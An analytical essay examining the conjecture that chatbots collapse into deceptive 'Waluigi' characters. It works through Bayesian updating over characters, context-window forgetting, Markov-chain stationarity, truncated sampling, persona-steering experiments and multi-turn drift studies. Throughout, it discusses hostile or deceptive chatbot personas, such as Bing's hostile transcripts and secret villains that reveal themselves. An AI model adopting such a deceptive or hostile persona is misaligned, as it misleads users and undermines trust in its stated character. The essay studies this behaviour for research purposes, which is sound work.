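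For ability, the pattern reverses. Participants thought that a very intelligent person could convincingly play a very unintelligent one, but not the other way round. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* (2017) gives the example of a slam dunk. One successful dunk is good evidence that a player can do it, but one miss is poor evidence that he can't, because even Michael Jordan missed occasionally. The asymmetry depends on which character can imitate the other. By Nardo's reasoning, one brilliant remark should reveal that a character who seems stupid is a clever one pretending, while a character who seems clever could make many blunders and still seem clever.

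Some immoral acts also reveal more about character than others. In Reeder and Brewer's theory, dishonesty and disloyalty are revealing, but mere unkindness isn't, because an observer can attribute it to a bad mood or to provocation. The stimuli in *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* include cheating on an exam as a revealing act and a rude response to a simple question as one that isn't. In the Bing transcripts that Nardo offers as evidence, the chatbot's hostility is closer to rudeness than to fraud. If a person had behaved like that once, observers would need to see much more before judging his character.

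How much a bad act counts also depends on how extreme it is. Rusconi and colleagues also review a study in which Wojciszke and colleagues described two good and two bad acts by the same person to participants. The bad acts counted for more when the acts were extreme, such as returning extra change and running away after causing an accident. This effect disappeared when the acts were moderate, such as admitting ignorance in an exam and jumping a queue.

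Rusconi and colleagues then studied moderate traits and acts directly. In their first study, 48 Italian students estimated how likely people with various traits were to act against those traits. They thought a fair person was more likely to behave unfairly than an unfair person was to behave fairly. The pattern held for concrete acts, such as omitting some information, and for both American and Italian participants. The researchers suggest that people judge this way to protect themselves, since it is safer to expect an occasional lapse from a good person than to expect decency from a bad one.

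Under Bayes' rule, such expectations can reverse Nardo's asymmetry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fair person acts unfairly 30% of the time and an unfair person acts fairly 20% of the time. One unfair act then multiplies the odds that someone is unfair by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. One fair act multiplies the odds that someone is fair by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, so good behaviour is the stronger evidence. Step 3 requires acts that sincere characters almost never perform, which excludes everyday lapses.

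Most of these experiments presented traits or acts in a list, but users see a chatbot's behaviour one turn at a time. *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* (Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund, 2017) used a format closer to a conversation. It asked 72 students to imagine moving to a new area and meeting eight neighbours. The students learned ten things about each neighbour, one at a time, and after each one they rated the neighbour's warmth from 0 to 100. Warmth included being trustworthy and moral as well as friendly. The acts were everyday ones, such as arriving late at an important meeting and falsely blaming the bus.

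The students' warmth ratings of mainly cold neighbours fell by 22 points on average, and those of mainly warm neighbours rose by 19, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The ratings of the mainly warm neighbours rose even though each had done two fairly cold things along the way. When the students predicted what the neighbours would do next, earlier warm acts influenced their predictions more than earlier cold ones, the opposite of what Reeder and Brewer's theory predicts. Two further experiments also failed to reproduce the expected asymmetries, including the reversed one for competence.

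## Whether limited memory makes the deceptive state permanent

Gao's objection depends on the record of good behavior continuing to grow. But once a model's context window is full, each new good turn pushes out an old one, and the record stops growing. Tom Shlomi and Abram Demski both defended Nardo on this basis in the comments on the original post. Demski argued that because old evidence drops out of memory, the deceiver's weight gets very small but never reaches zero, so the model eventually collapses. Shlomi worked out an example, which is the strongest defense of the argument in the thread.

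### A window of ten letters

Shlomi limited the model's memory to the last ten letters in Hebbar's example, which has a sincere character who always writes A and a deceiver who writes A or B with equal chance. After ten A's in a row, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of the sincere character, the same as with unlimited memory. An eleventh A would double those odds if memory were unlimited, but here it leaves them unchanged because the oldest A drops out and the window still holds ten A's. The deceiver's weight therefore can't fall below 1/1025, and the chance of a B can't fall below half of that, 1/2050 per turn.

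A chatbot with unlimited memory that has written ten A's has a 0.1% chance of ever writing a B. If its window holds only the last ten letters, it is certain to write a B eventually, after another 2,050 turns on average.

Shlomi also changed the deceiver so that he writes only B's after his first one, since he then has no reason to keep pretending. The first B rules out the sincere character, and the deceiver continues until the window holds ten B's. This state is absorbing, and every conversation that goes on long enough reaches it. Steps 3 and 6 of Nardo's argument are both true of this model.

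Nardo's *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* contains almost the same model, with the letters F for friendly and U for unfriendly. If the window contains a U, the deceiver prints only U. The window ends up full of U's, whatever the starting text.

Nardo replied that Demski was correct and that a finite context window favours characters that a short text can establish. A sincere character needs a long record to earn trust, and the window cuts that record short.

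### A deceiver who never settles

Shlomi's example changes both the model's memory and the deceiver's behaviour after he is exposed. We can find out which change matters by keeping the ten-letter window but restoring Hebbar's original deceiver, who tosses a coin on every turn whether or not he has been caught.

The first B still comes sooner or later. While there is a B in the window, the sincere character has a weight of zero and the deceiver writes every letter. But the deceiver writes A half of the time, so he will eventually write ten A's in a row by chance, which takes 2,046 turns on average. The last B, which was the only remaining evidence against the sincere character, then drops out of the window, and the sincere character's weight jumps from zero to 1024/1025 in a single turn.

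So the chatbot alternates forever between two conditions. On average, its window contains no B for 2,050 turns, then at least one B for 2,046. It spends about half its time in each condition, which matches the starting weights.

If you draw one character according to the starting weights, let him write forever, and look at only ten letters from the middle of his text, the probabilities for the next letter are exactly those that the model with the short window would give. The mix of ten-letter stretches in such texts therefore stays the same from turn to turn under the model, and the model settles into that mix in the long run. This reasoning works for any number of characters and any starting weights, provided that the characters' habits never change. If Hebbar's deceiver started with 1% of the weight, there would be a B in the window about 1% of the time.

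Forgetting alone therefore doesn't favour the deceiver. It raises his weight after a long good record, but it also restores the sincere character after a bad act, and the two effects balance. The deceiver in Shlomi's example wins because he changes permanently when he is exposed. The table shows how much this matters in intermediate cases, where the deceiver still tosses a fair coin while there is no B in the window, but writes B's at a different rate while there is one.

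| Exposed deceiver's chance of a B per turn | Average turns until the window is clean again | Share of time with a clean window |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 411 | 83% |
| 50% | 2,046 | 50% |
| 60% | 15,893 | 11% |
| 90% | 11 billion | 0.00002% |
| 100% | never | 0% |

If a deceptive character becomes slightly more careful after a slip, the chatbot still behaves well most of the time, but if the character becomes much bolder, the deceptive state is effectively permanent. Which of these happens depends on what exposed deceivers do next in the texts the model learned from, not on the size of the context window.

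The floor of 1/1025 is also open to doubt. Shlomi's calculation treats the ten A's as the first ten letters of a text, although the beginning is missing. Ten A's from the middle of a long text are much stronger evidence of sincerity, because his deceiver would probably have given himself away before then. Suppose the training texts are 1,000 letters long, half by each of Shlomi's characters, and the model learns from ten-letter stretches from anywhere in them. A run of ten A's is then followed by a B about once in a million cases, rather than once in 2,050. Collapse is still certain, but it takes about a million turns, a thousand times the length of any training text.

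### How the wait depends on the window

A window of ten letters is convenient for arithmetic, but real windows hold far more. Take a deceiver with a defection rate of $h$ and a starting weight of one half, facing a sincere character who never slips, and let the window hold $n$ turns. Once it is full of good turns, the average wait for a revealing act is

$$\frac{1}{h}\left(1 + \frac{1}{(1-h)^{n}}\right).$$

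If the deceiver defects on 0.1% of turns and the window holds 1,000 turns, a full window of good behaviour lowers his weight only from 50% to 27%, and the average wait for a defection is about 3,700 turns. If he defects on 1% of turns, the same window lowers his weight to 0.004%, and the average wait is over two million turns.

| Defection rate | Window of 100 turns | Window of 1,000 turns | Window of 10,000 turns |
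|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20,100 turns | 21,100 turns | 37,200 turns |
| 0.1% | 2,100 turns | 3,700 turns | 22 million turns |
| 1% | 370 turns | 2.3 million turns | about $4 \times 10^{45}$ turns |

A longer window nearly eliminates a deceiver who would slip many times within it, but makes little difference to one so patient that he would rarely slip. The average wait for a slip is shortest with a deceiver who would slip slightly more than once per window, and it is still about 3.6 full windows of text. It rises to about 270 windows if he starts with 1% of the weight instead of 50%.

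If each turn takes 100 tokens, GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens holds about 20 turns, and the 32,768-token version of GPT-4 holds about 328. In this example, Bob the croissant-hater starts with a 10% chance of being a deceiver who praises croissants on 5% of turns, while a sincere Bob never praises them. Once the window is full, Bob takes about 520 more turns on average to praise croissants with GPT-3, and 3.6 billion with GPT-4. Windows grew further after that, and RogerDearnaley, commenting later under *Remarks*, described those of the leading models as "novel-length".

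Nardo instead wrote that long windows generally make absorbing states "stickier". This is right, because a longer window holds more evidence and so makes the model surer of whichever character it is playing, but the effect applies to the good character too. If Hebbar's window grows from ten letters to twenty, the average stay in each condition rises from about two thousand turns to about two million.

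### Whether chatbots forget in this way

Several readers of *Remarks* doubted that deleting the oldest token describes well how people use these models. Neel Nanda asked where this happens in practice, and predicted that nearly all interesting behaviour would occur within GPT-4's 32,000-token context window. Nardo conceded that others had raised the same doubt, but expected people to find ways of filling any window, for example with facts about the user or recent news.

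If Nanda is right, the repair rarely applies. While the whole conversation is still in the model's context window, none of it has been lost, so Gao's objection applies in full.

Another reader, LeBleu, pointed out that OpenAI's programming interface deleted nothing. If a text was too long for the window, the interface returned an error, and the developer had to decide what to cut. LeBleu's own program used a tool that had the model summarise the oldest messages and put the summary before the rest. One line of summary can preserve the evidence of many messages. "Bob has insulted croissants 400 times" keeps the deceiver's weight as low as the 400 insults did, if the model treats it as true. But if the summary keeps the line "Bob has admitted that he was lying", the confession never drops out of the window, and the chatbot cannot go back as Hebbar's deceiver could.

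Developers can also keep the opening instructions in place and delete only what comes after them. Robert_AIZI assumed that ChatGPT did this, since otherwise users could have escaped its hidden instructions by typing until the instructions fell out of the window. He added a letter L to Nardo's toy model. The chatbot never writes L, but it behaves like the sincere character as long as L is in the window. The chatbot eventually turns unfriendly if L can drop out, but if L stays at the front, a window of L followed by F's is stable forever.

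This works because Robert_AIZI's L fits only the sincere character. Ordinary instructions also fit a deceiver. For example, a story about a secret croissant-lover might begin with "Bob hates croissants", so keeping that line in the context window may preserve the characters' starting weights without ruling out the deceiver.

Forgetting can also be gradual. RogerDearnaley noted that as the text in a long context window grows, models get worse at recalling it, especially the parts far from both the beginning and the end. A turn of good behavior may therefore count for less as evidence long before it drops out of the window.

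### Why no text is strictly inescapable

Shlomi's absorbing state depends on probabilities of exactly zero, because his sincere character never writes a B and his exposed deceiver never writes an A. As Korbak observed, real models that sample from all of their tokens have no such zeros. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024), Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues worked out the consequences. They credit Nardo's follow-up post in a footnote with a similar but less detailed idea.

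The chain's states are all the texts that fit in the window. While a text is shorter than the window, every step makes it longer, so the chain never returns to it. Once a window of $K$ tokens is full, the model can replace its contents with any other $K$-token text in exactly $K$ steps at any temperature above zero, however improbable the text. The chain can therefore leave any set of full windows that doesn't include all of them.

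The chain therefore has a single stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time spent in each text and doesn't depend on the prompt. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) states the general condition for simpler models that predict each token from a fixed number of earlier ones. If every context can eventually lead to every other, and the chain doesn't cycle with a fixed period, the shares of time in a single long run converge to the stationary distribution. Shlomi's model doesn't meet this condition, because only another B can follow ten B's.

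For Nardo's conjecture, this means that a model that has confessed to being a deceiver will, if it runs long enough, write a full window of sincere text again, and it will also confess again. Neither condition is absorbing, so both are metastable at most. This may matter very little, as a small change to Shlomi's example shows. If the sincere character has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a B, then after ten B's his weight is about $2 \times 10^{-40}$, and the average wait for an A is about $5 \times 10^{39}$ turns. A computer might round a probability that small down to zero.

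Zekri and colleagues also give a limit on how slowly the chain can approach its long-run shares. After $n$ tokens, the probability of any particular text differs from its long-run share by at most

$$(1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K \rfloor - 1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in $K$ steps. For a real model, this is almost no help. The probabilities of all possible next windows add up to one, so the smallest can't exceed one divided by the number of windows, which for GPT-3 is about $10^{-9628}$. The formula promises nothing until the model has filled its window a comparable number of times. A model that picked every token at random would have an $\varepsilon$ just as tiny, yet it would forget its starting text completely after one window. The proof that a deceiver can switch back is sound, but it can't tell a delay of one window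 from a delay longer than the age of the universe.

Temperature has a large effect on the delay. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model with a three-digit window on 40 zeros and ones. The chain reached its long-run distribution after 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and after 30 steps at a temperature of 2. At 0.2, it had not reached it after a million steps. Lowering the temperature makes the likeliest tokens even more likely, so the same trained model can leave a state quickly at one temperature and be practically stuck in it at another.

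*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) reports such traps in models that fill in hidden words instead of continuing a text. A program repeatedly hides a word in a sentence and replaces it with a word to which the model gives a high probability. At moderate to low temperatures, some runs got stuck on the same sentence for thousands of steps. These states are metastable in the strict sense, because the alternatives to each word are unlikely but still possible. However, each trap is a particular sentence, while a character can say many different things and might be easier or harder to leave.

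### Truncated sampling and finished conversations

Many programs don't sample from all tokens. Top-k sampling uses only the $k$ most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling uses only the most probable ones that together make up some share of the probability, such as 95%. Every other token has a probability of exactly zero, so strictly absorbing sets become possible again.

Absorbing states need not be deceptive. In Shlomi's example, which has a ten-letter window and a deceiver who writes only B's once exposed, nucleus sampling at 95% can make the good state permanent too. After four A's in a row, the model gives A a probability of 97.1%, so the sampler excludes B. The next letter must then be A, which raises the probability of A further, and B stays excluded. The chatbot has a 53% chance of writing those four A's, so it stays good permanently in 53% of conversations and turns bad permanently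 in the other 47%. Without the truncation, it would eventually turn bad in all of them.

Truncation can also prevent a return to the sincere character. If an exposed deceiver has a 2% chance per turn of saying something that would restore the sincere character, the same setting might cut this chance to zero. Its effect on a real chatbot depends on whether the words that lead from one character to the other are rare at every step. A change of character could start with a very common word, such as "but", which no truncation would remove.

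Conversations also end. Korbak suggested in the comments under *Remarks* that it would be more natural to follow a text only up to the token that marks its end, and this token is an absorbing state in the strict sense. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) uses a standard theorem to show that, in models with finitely many states, the text ends with probability 1 if the end can be reached from every state the model can enter. The end is then the only absorbing state. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) notes that no other state can be reached after the end, so one long run no longer reveals the statistics of the whole process.

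If the conversation ends, the chatbot has to collapse before then. Suppose that in Shlomi's example the user has a 2% chance of leaving after each turn, so that a conversation lasts about 50 turns on average. A chatbot with a clean window then has only a 2.4% chance of writing a B before the user leaves, although it would be certain to write one if the conversation never ended. For the same reason, a deceiver who would recover after 2,046 turns will hardly ever do so before the user leaves.

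### Other traps

Nardo's final position is weaker than the one in the original post. Nardo conceded that collapse is not inevitable, and wrote in *Remarks* that deceivers are neither the only absorbing sets nor the most likely ones.

Repetitive text is the main alternative to deceptive characters as an absorbing state. One of Nardo's examples is a window full of "the dog and the dog and the dog and". Each new word pushes out the oldest one, so the window cycles through three versions of the text, beginning with "the", "dog" and "and". The three versions together are nearly absorbing, though no single one is. Another example is a window of random zeros and ones, after which Nardo expected the model to keep producing random digits.

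Mikhail Samin disagreed that a model producing random binary digits would keep doing so. He argued that patterns would appear by chance, the model would continue them, and the text would become less and less random. Nardo answered that order disappears more easily than it emerges. Their example had only two symbols and neither had measured anything, so it is hard to be confident about how difficult it is for a model to stop playing a deceptive character in ordinary dialogue.

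*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some experimental evidence for repetition. Models rephrased a sentence, then rephrased the result, and so on for 50 rounds. When they always chose the most probable token, the sentences soon stopped changing or alternated between a few near-identical versions. With random sampling, this took longer. Without random sampling, some repetition is unavoidable, because a deterministic process with finitely many possible texts must eventually return to an earlier one and then follow the same path again. But the models began repeating within a few rounds, far sooner than the number of possible texts would suggest. Rephrasing is a narrow task, and conversations with a human vary much more.

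If there are several traps, the outcome depends on which one the chatbot reaches first and which is harder to leave. Suppose it has a 0.01% chance per turn of collapsing into a deceiver and a 0.04% chance of falling into a loop. It then becomes a deceiver first in only 20% of conversations. If an exposed deceiver also has a 0.04% chance per turn of falling into a loop, and loops are permanent, the deceiver lasts 2,500 turns on average and every conversation eventually ends in repetition. A commenter called cousin_it made a similar prediction, that the loss of old tokens would eventually leave models stuck in a "mumble loop".

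These limits all concern very long runs, but one reader thought that deceivers emerged sooner than GPT-3's window could explain, and asked whether limited memory was the only cause. Demski answered that he had never seen early collapse himself. If it does happen, forgetting can't be the cause, because nothing drops out of the window until it is full. The cause would have to be a deceiver with a high starting weight, the user's lines, or a model that doesn't weigh its characters by Bayes' rule.

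## Whether models weigh characters as the argument assumes

Nardo's argument and Gao's objection both assume that a model averages over characters and reweights them by Bayes' rule. Nardo claimed only that models do this approximately. Researchers have since measured how close the approximation is, but they used coin tosses and personality questions rather than stories about deceptive characters.

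### A test with coin tosses

Suppose a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial, and a language model makes up the other 50, one at a time. The invented results add no information, so the model's prediction for patient 100, averaged over many attempts, should equal its prediction for patient 51. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) call this the martingale property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, and treat it as a requirement for any Bayesian who believes the order of the patients is irrelevant. It is stricter than the rule that a character's expected weight stays constant, which holds even if order matters.

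In-context learning is learning from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. To test it, the researchers gave models a list of random values and had them continue the list many times. They checked whether the average value stayed constant along the continuations, and whether each value was as closely related to distant later values as to the next one. They compared the results with the range a reference Bayesian model would produce.

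| Type of value | Values given | Values added by the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the range, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| Zeros and ones | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients described in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

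The other models were Llama 2, Mistral 7B and two sizes of GPT-3. On sequences of zeros and ones, the larger GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to follow instructions may explain this. If so, the assumption fits chatbots less well than the raw text predictors that Nardo's theory starts from. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and the data were deliberately artificial.

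The researchers kept the continuations short because longer ones often went wrong. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, 63% of 100-step continuations will go wrong at some point.

They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This is fair for coin tosses, but a model could fail the same test on stories while following Bayes' rule. In Hebbar's example, the deceiver always tosses a coin, so the chance of a B, calculated before the first turn, is 25% on every turn. Shlomi's deceiver writes only B's after his first one, so this chance rises from 25% on the first turn to 37.5% on the second and almost 50% by the tenth. Shlomi's mixture obeys Bayes' rule but violates the martingale property because its characters change over time.

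The violations make it risky to rely on Ville's bound, because the bound assumes exact updating and these models drifted when they read their own output, even in a very simple task. But drift in a list of coin tosses doesn't show whether a chatbot would drift towards giving the deceptive character more weight or less.

### How examples in the prompt bring out a persona

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to Nardo's subject in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They put up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" in a prompt, each with the answer a certain persona would give. The personas included a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. The researchers measured the probability that the model would answer a new question as the persona would.

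They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state to push it towards a persona or away from it. Their formula for the odds in favour of the persona is

$$\log(\text{odds}) = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ the strength of the steering. The other four numbers come from fitting the formula to the data. The starting odds determine $b$, while $a$ and $\gamma$ measure how much steering and examples count. If $\alpha$ is above zero, each additional example counts for less than the one before.

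With the invented values $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$ and no steering, the persona has a probability of 0.2% without any examples, 12% after 16, 50% after 36, 88% after 64 and 98% after 100. The logarithm of the odds rises smoothly, but the probability stays low for a while and then climbs steeply. A user might think that the model had suddenly revealed its true character, although no single answer was decisive. An abrupt change in a chatbot's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a single act revealed its character.

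The examples needed to reach even odds number

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If steering adds 2 to the log odds, $N^*$ falls from 36 to 16, and if it subtracts 2, $N^*$ rises to 64. Steering thus works like a change in the starting weights, but only up to a point, since very strong steering reduced the models' answers to chance.

For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the correlation between the formula's predictions and the measured probabilities averaged 0.98. The formula also fitted two other small models and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted personas after only a few examples. A curve with four adjustable numbers can fit many S-shaped data sets, so a high correlation alone is modest support for Bayes' rule. The formula also predicted the crossover points well at steering strengths left out of the fit, which is stronger support. However,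 the researchers fitted averages over many prompts, and a single conversation may behave less regularly.

Every example in these prompts matched the persona, so the experiments can't show whether the shift is reversible. The derivation of the formula implies that it is, because answers for and against the persona have equal weight. Thirty-six answers of each kind would cancel and leave the starting odds unchanged, so the persona would be no harder to leave than to enter. Nardo's asymmetry is missing because neither a yes nor a no is nearly impossible, with or without the persona. A confession of treason might shift the odds much more.

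### Why discounting matters for Gao's objection

The exponent $1-\alpha$ departs from Bayes' rule. Under that rule, 100 equally informative examples count 100 times as much as one, but with $\alpha=0.5$ they count only 10 times as much. Bigelow and colleagues include the exponent because earlier experiments found that models learn from long prompts in this slower way.

Gao's objection is much weaker if models also discount their own good behaviour. Suppose Bob's deceiver again starts with a weight of 10% and defects on 5% of turns, while a sincere Bob never praises croissants. With $\alpha=0.5$, 100 insults count as only 10, so they lower the deceiver's weight to 6.2% instead of 0.07%.

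| | Exact Bayes' rule | Discounting with $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver's weight after 100 good turns | 0.07% | 6.2% |
| Chance that Bob praises croissants within 100 turns | 9.9% | 31% |
| Chance that he ever does | 10% | 98% |

Gao is right that collapse isn't certain, since the risks on successive turns still add up to a finite total. But the starting weight no longer limits the risk, because a chatbot that updates too slowly leaves the deceptive character more turns in which it could appear after a Bayesian would have dismissed it. The value of $\alpha$ is invented, and the researchers, not the models, wrote the examples in the prompts, so somebody would have to measure how models treat their own earlier lines.

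### Multiplying characters instead of averaging them

A model could also combine its characters without averaging them. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat a model as a group of "subagents", each of which is a probability distribution over outcomes. They multiply the subagents' probabilities, with the weights as exponents:

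$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}.$$

The weights $\beta_i$ sum to one, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one too. Most language models compute a score for each token in their last step and convert the scores into probabilities. If several parts of the network each add to the scores, this multiplies probabilities as in this formula.

Suppose the sincere Bob has a weight of 0.9 and the deceiver, who praises croissants on 5% of turns, has a weight of 0.1.

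| Sincere Bob's chance of praising croissants | Model's chance if it averages | Model's chance if it multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.51% | 0.019% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.50% | 0.0003% |
| 0 | 0.50% | 0% |

An act that is impossible for the sincere Bob is still possible for the model if it averages the characters' probabilities, but not if it multiplies them. Lee and colleagues assume that every probability is above zero, which excludes the last row, but the rows above it already show the pattern. Step 2 of Nardo's argument, that an act likely for the deceiver is somewhat likely for the chatbot, is true of an average but can be badly wrong for a product.

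There is still a good reason to expect averaging. If 10% of stories like Bob's have a secret croissant-lover who gives himself away with a compliment on 5% of turns, compliments appear on about 0.5% of turns across all those stories. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting 0.5%, not 0.019%, and a large network can learn to produce that figure even though its last step adds scores. Multiplication better describes how several traits combine in one character, since a polite Frenchman's next line has to suit both a polite man and a Frenchman.

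Lee and colleagues prefer multiplication for a different reason. They measure a subagent's welfare by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to what happens, and prove that if averaging makes some subagents better off, it makes others worse off. Multiplication can benefit all of them if there are at least three possible outcomes. These results follow from their definition of welfare and are not evidence of how a trained model combines characters.

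In their result about the opposite character, if the weight of a subagent called "Luigi" rises while the model's overall behaviour stays almost the same, something must push the other way. Suppose Luigi raises the logarithm of some probability by one unit, "Waluigi" lowers it by one, and a neutral subagent does neither. Adding 0.1 to Luigi's weight at the neutral subagent's expense raises the model's logarithm by 0.1 units. Waluigi's weight then has to rise by at least 0.07 if the model may move by only 0.03, but needn't rise at all if the model may move by 0.1.

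So the result depends on holding the model's behaviour nearly fixed. Developers often penalise large changes during training, but someone who asks for a politer chatbot usually wants its behaviour to change. Reducing the weight of another friendly subagent can also offset Luigi's gain. The paper singles out a special case with only one opposed subagent, in which no other subagent loses weight, and derives that the opposed one must gain. That case cannot arise because the weights add up to one, so if Luigi gains and no other friendly subagent loses, Waluigi must lose.

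In this theory, Waluigi is just a distribution that opposes Luigi, and it need not imitate any other character. The theory also covers only a single moment, with no rule for how weights change as a conversation continues. It therefore bears on whether promoting a good character strengthens its opposite, but not on whether the opposite stays dominant once it takes over.

### Many ways to divide the same model

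As Nardo admitted with the coin example, different mixtures can describe the same model equally well. A reader of *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* calls the choice between them the "Preferred Decomposition Problem". The problem is no easier if the characters' distributions are multiplied instead of averaged, because Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be written as a product of any number of different subagents' distributions.

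For example, suppose Bob praises croissants on 1% of turns, which is odds of 1 to 99. With equal weights, he could be the product of a character with odds of 1 to 9,900 and one who praises them about half the time, or of two less extreme characters with odds of 1 to 990 and 1 to 9.9. Nobody can tell from Bob's next line which pair produced it, or how often the worse character would praise croissants.

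If a model averages over characters, and each character has a fixed chance of misbehaving on every turn regardless of what came before, then the probabilities of all possible conversations determine the characters' weights. But this condition excludes deceivers who wait for a signal and those who change permanently once exposed. Nardo's conjecture is mainly about these characters, so a claim that "the deceiver has 1% of the weight" needs an independent reason for dividing the model into characters that way.

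### What kind of text the model is continuing

A commenter called Qumeric raised a different objection under the original post, arguing that a chat model first infers what kind of text it is continuing, and that dialogues with an assistant may contain no secret villains. Bob's croissant scene reads like the start of a novel, unlike a request for help with a spreadsheet.

The mixture can easily account for this. Suppose a model gives 99% of the weight to "assistant dialogue", which has no deceivers, and 1% to "fiction", where one character in ten is a deceiver. Deceivers then have a total weight of only 0.1%. If they perform a revealing act on 5% of turns, the chance of such an act is 1 in 20,000 per turn.

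The protection is weaker after a bad act, because the act is evidence about the kind of text as well as the character. If such an act has a 1 in 100,000 chance per turn in assistant dialogues and a 1 in 10,000 chance for sincere characters in fiction, a single bad act raises the deceiver's weight from 0.1% to 82%. So Qumeric's objection is a good reason to expect fewer collapses, but it has little bearing on recovery.

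The premise may also become less true over time. The transcripts of Bing turning hostile are dialogues with an assistant, and developers could train later models on them. Early chatbots had the opposite problem of too few examples. According to *LLMs roleplay characters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, companies mostly specified how the assistant should act and left the model to infer what kind of person acts that way.

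### Anthropic's persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a more recent version of the idea that language models play characters. A model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, they propose, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

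They survey evidence from models' behaviour, from how training generalises and from the study of models' internal workings. Some of the behaviour is oddly human. For example, Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account, mentions that Claude once told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and a tie. Developers had no reason to train Claude to say that, but a character based on human beings might well say it. However, a model that merely copies common phrases from human text could make the same mistake.

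Training a model on a narrow kind of harmful material, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Envisioning's glossary entry *Persona selection model* attributes this to the model shifting towards a dark character, which fits such material better than the helpful Assistant does. This supports the view that one bad habit can count as evidence about a whole personality. But the training changed the model itself, whereas the collapse Nardo describes happens within a conversation.

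The persona selection model doesn't imply that a change of character is permanent, or that it is temporary. A language model that has learned many characters, and been trained on one far more than the rest, may switch to another and stay there, or may switch back in the next sentence. Showing that a character is an absorbing state also requires Nardo's claim that a bad act permanently rules out the good character, or some other reason why the model can't return to it.

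*LLMs roleplay characters* reads the theory to mean that post-training teaches a model that one persona writes all of its text. If post-training fully succeeds, the Assistant has 100% of the weight, like the moody Bob, who is sometimes rude about croissants and sometimes kind. A hostile reply is then a lapse by the Assistant, and what follows depends on how such a character usually behaves after one.

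## What long conversations show about drift

Researchers have tested for drift, the gradual movement of a chatbot's behaviour away from its initial character, in several kinds of long conversation, and most found it. Nardo's conjecture predicts drift, but so does any theory on which chatbots leave their initial character and later return to it. To distinguish these theories, researchers need to measure how often chatbots return as well as how often they leave.

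### What one-way collapse would look like

Suppose the two-state chatbot described earlier has a switch rate of 2% per turn. If it never turns good again, 64% of conversations are in the bad state after 50 turns. If it has a 20% chance per turn of turning good again, the share stays near 9%. For a switch rate $s$ and a return rate $r$, the share after $n$ turns is

$$\frac{s}{s+r}\left(1-(1-s-r)^n\right).$$

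| Turns | Bad share if it never returns | Bad share if it returns on 2% of turns | Bad share if it returns on 20% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.9% | 13.9% | 7.8% |
| 15 | 26% | 23% | 8.9% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% | 9.1% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% | 9.1% |

Slow returns are hard to detect in short conversations. Over 100 conversations of 15 turns each, a chatbot that never leaves the bad state once it enters would end about 26 of them in that state. One that leaves after 50 turns on average would end about 23 there, a difference that chance alone could produce.

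Counting the conversations that ever go bad doesn't help test the claim either. The chance of a first switch depends only on the switch rate, so 64% of conversations include a bad turn within 50 turns whatever the return rate is.

The share of bad conversations can level off whether or not any of them recover. A 2% switch rate and a 20% return rate would keep the share at about 9%, but the average would look much the same if 9% of conversations went bad early and stayed bad while the other 91% stayed good. Gao's objection predicts a curve like this, since it limits how many conversations collapse but leaves open what happens to those that do. A plateau is therefore evidence against inevitable collapse, but finding out whether collapse is permanent requires following individual conversations.

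### Drift within eight rounds

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which two copies of a chatbot talked to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. For example, one had to reply in French and the other had to be full of joy.

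To test the French speaker in round five, the researchers took the recorded conversation, replaced the partner's fifth message with a test question about what the French speaker does in London as a tourist, and had it answer again. A short program then estimated the probability that the answer was in French. The researchers repeated this for every round of 200 conversations, drawing the instructions at random from a set of 100 that covered languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember.

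LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and less over the eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, although it had access only to the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted as well. In Nardo's theory, a character who drops the act turns into his opposite, whereas these chatbots became more like their partners. A French speaker with a joyful partner, for example, would tend towards joy.

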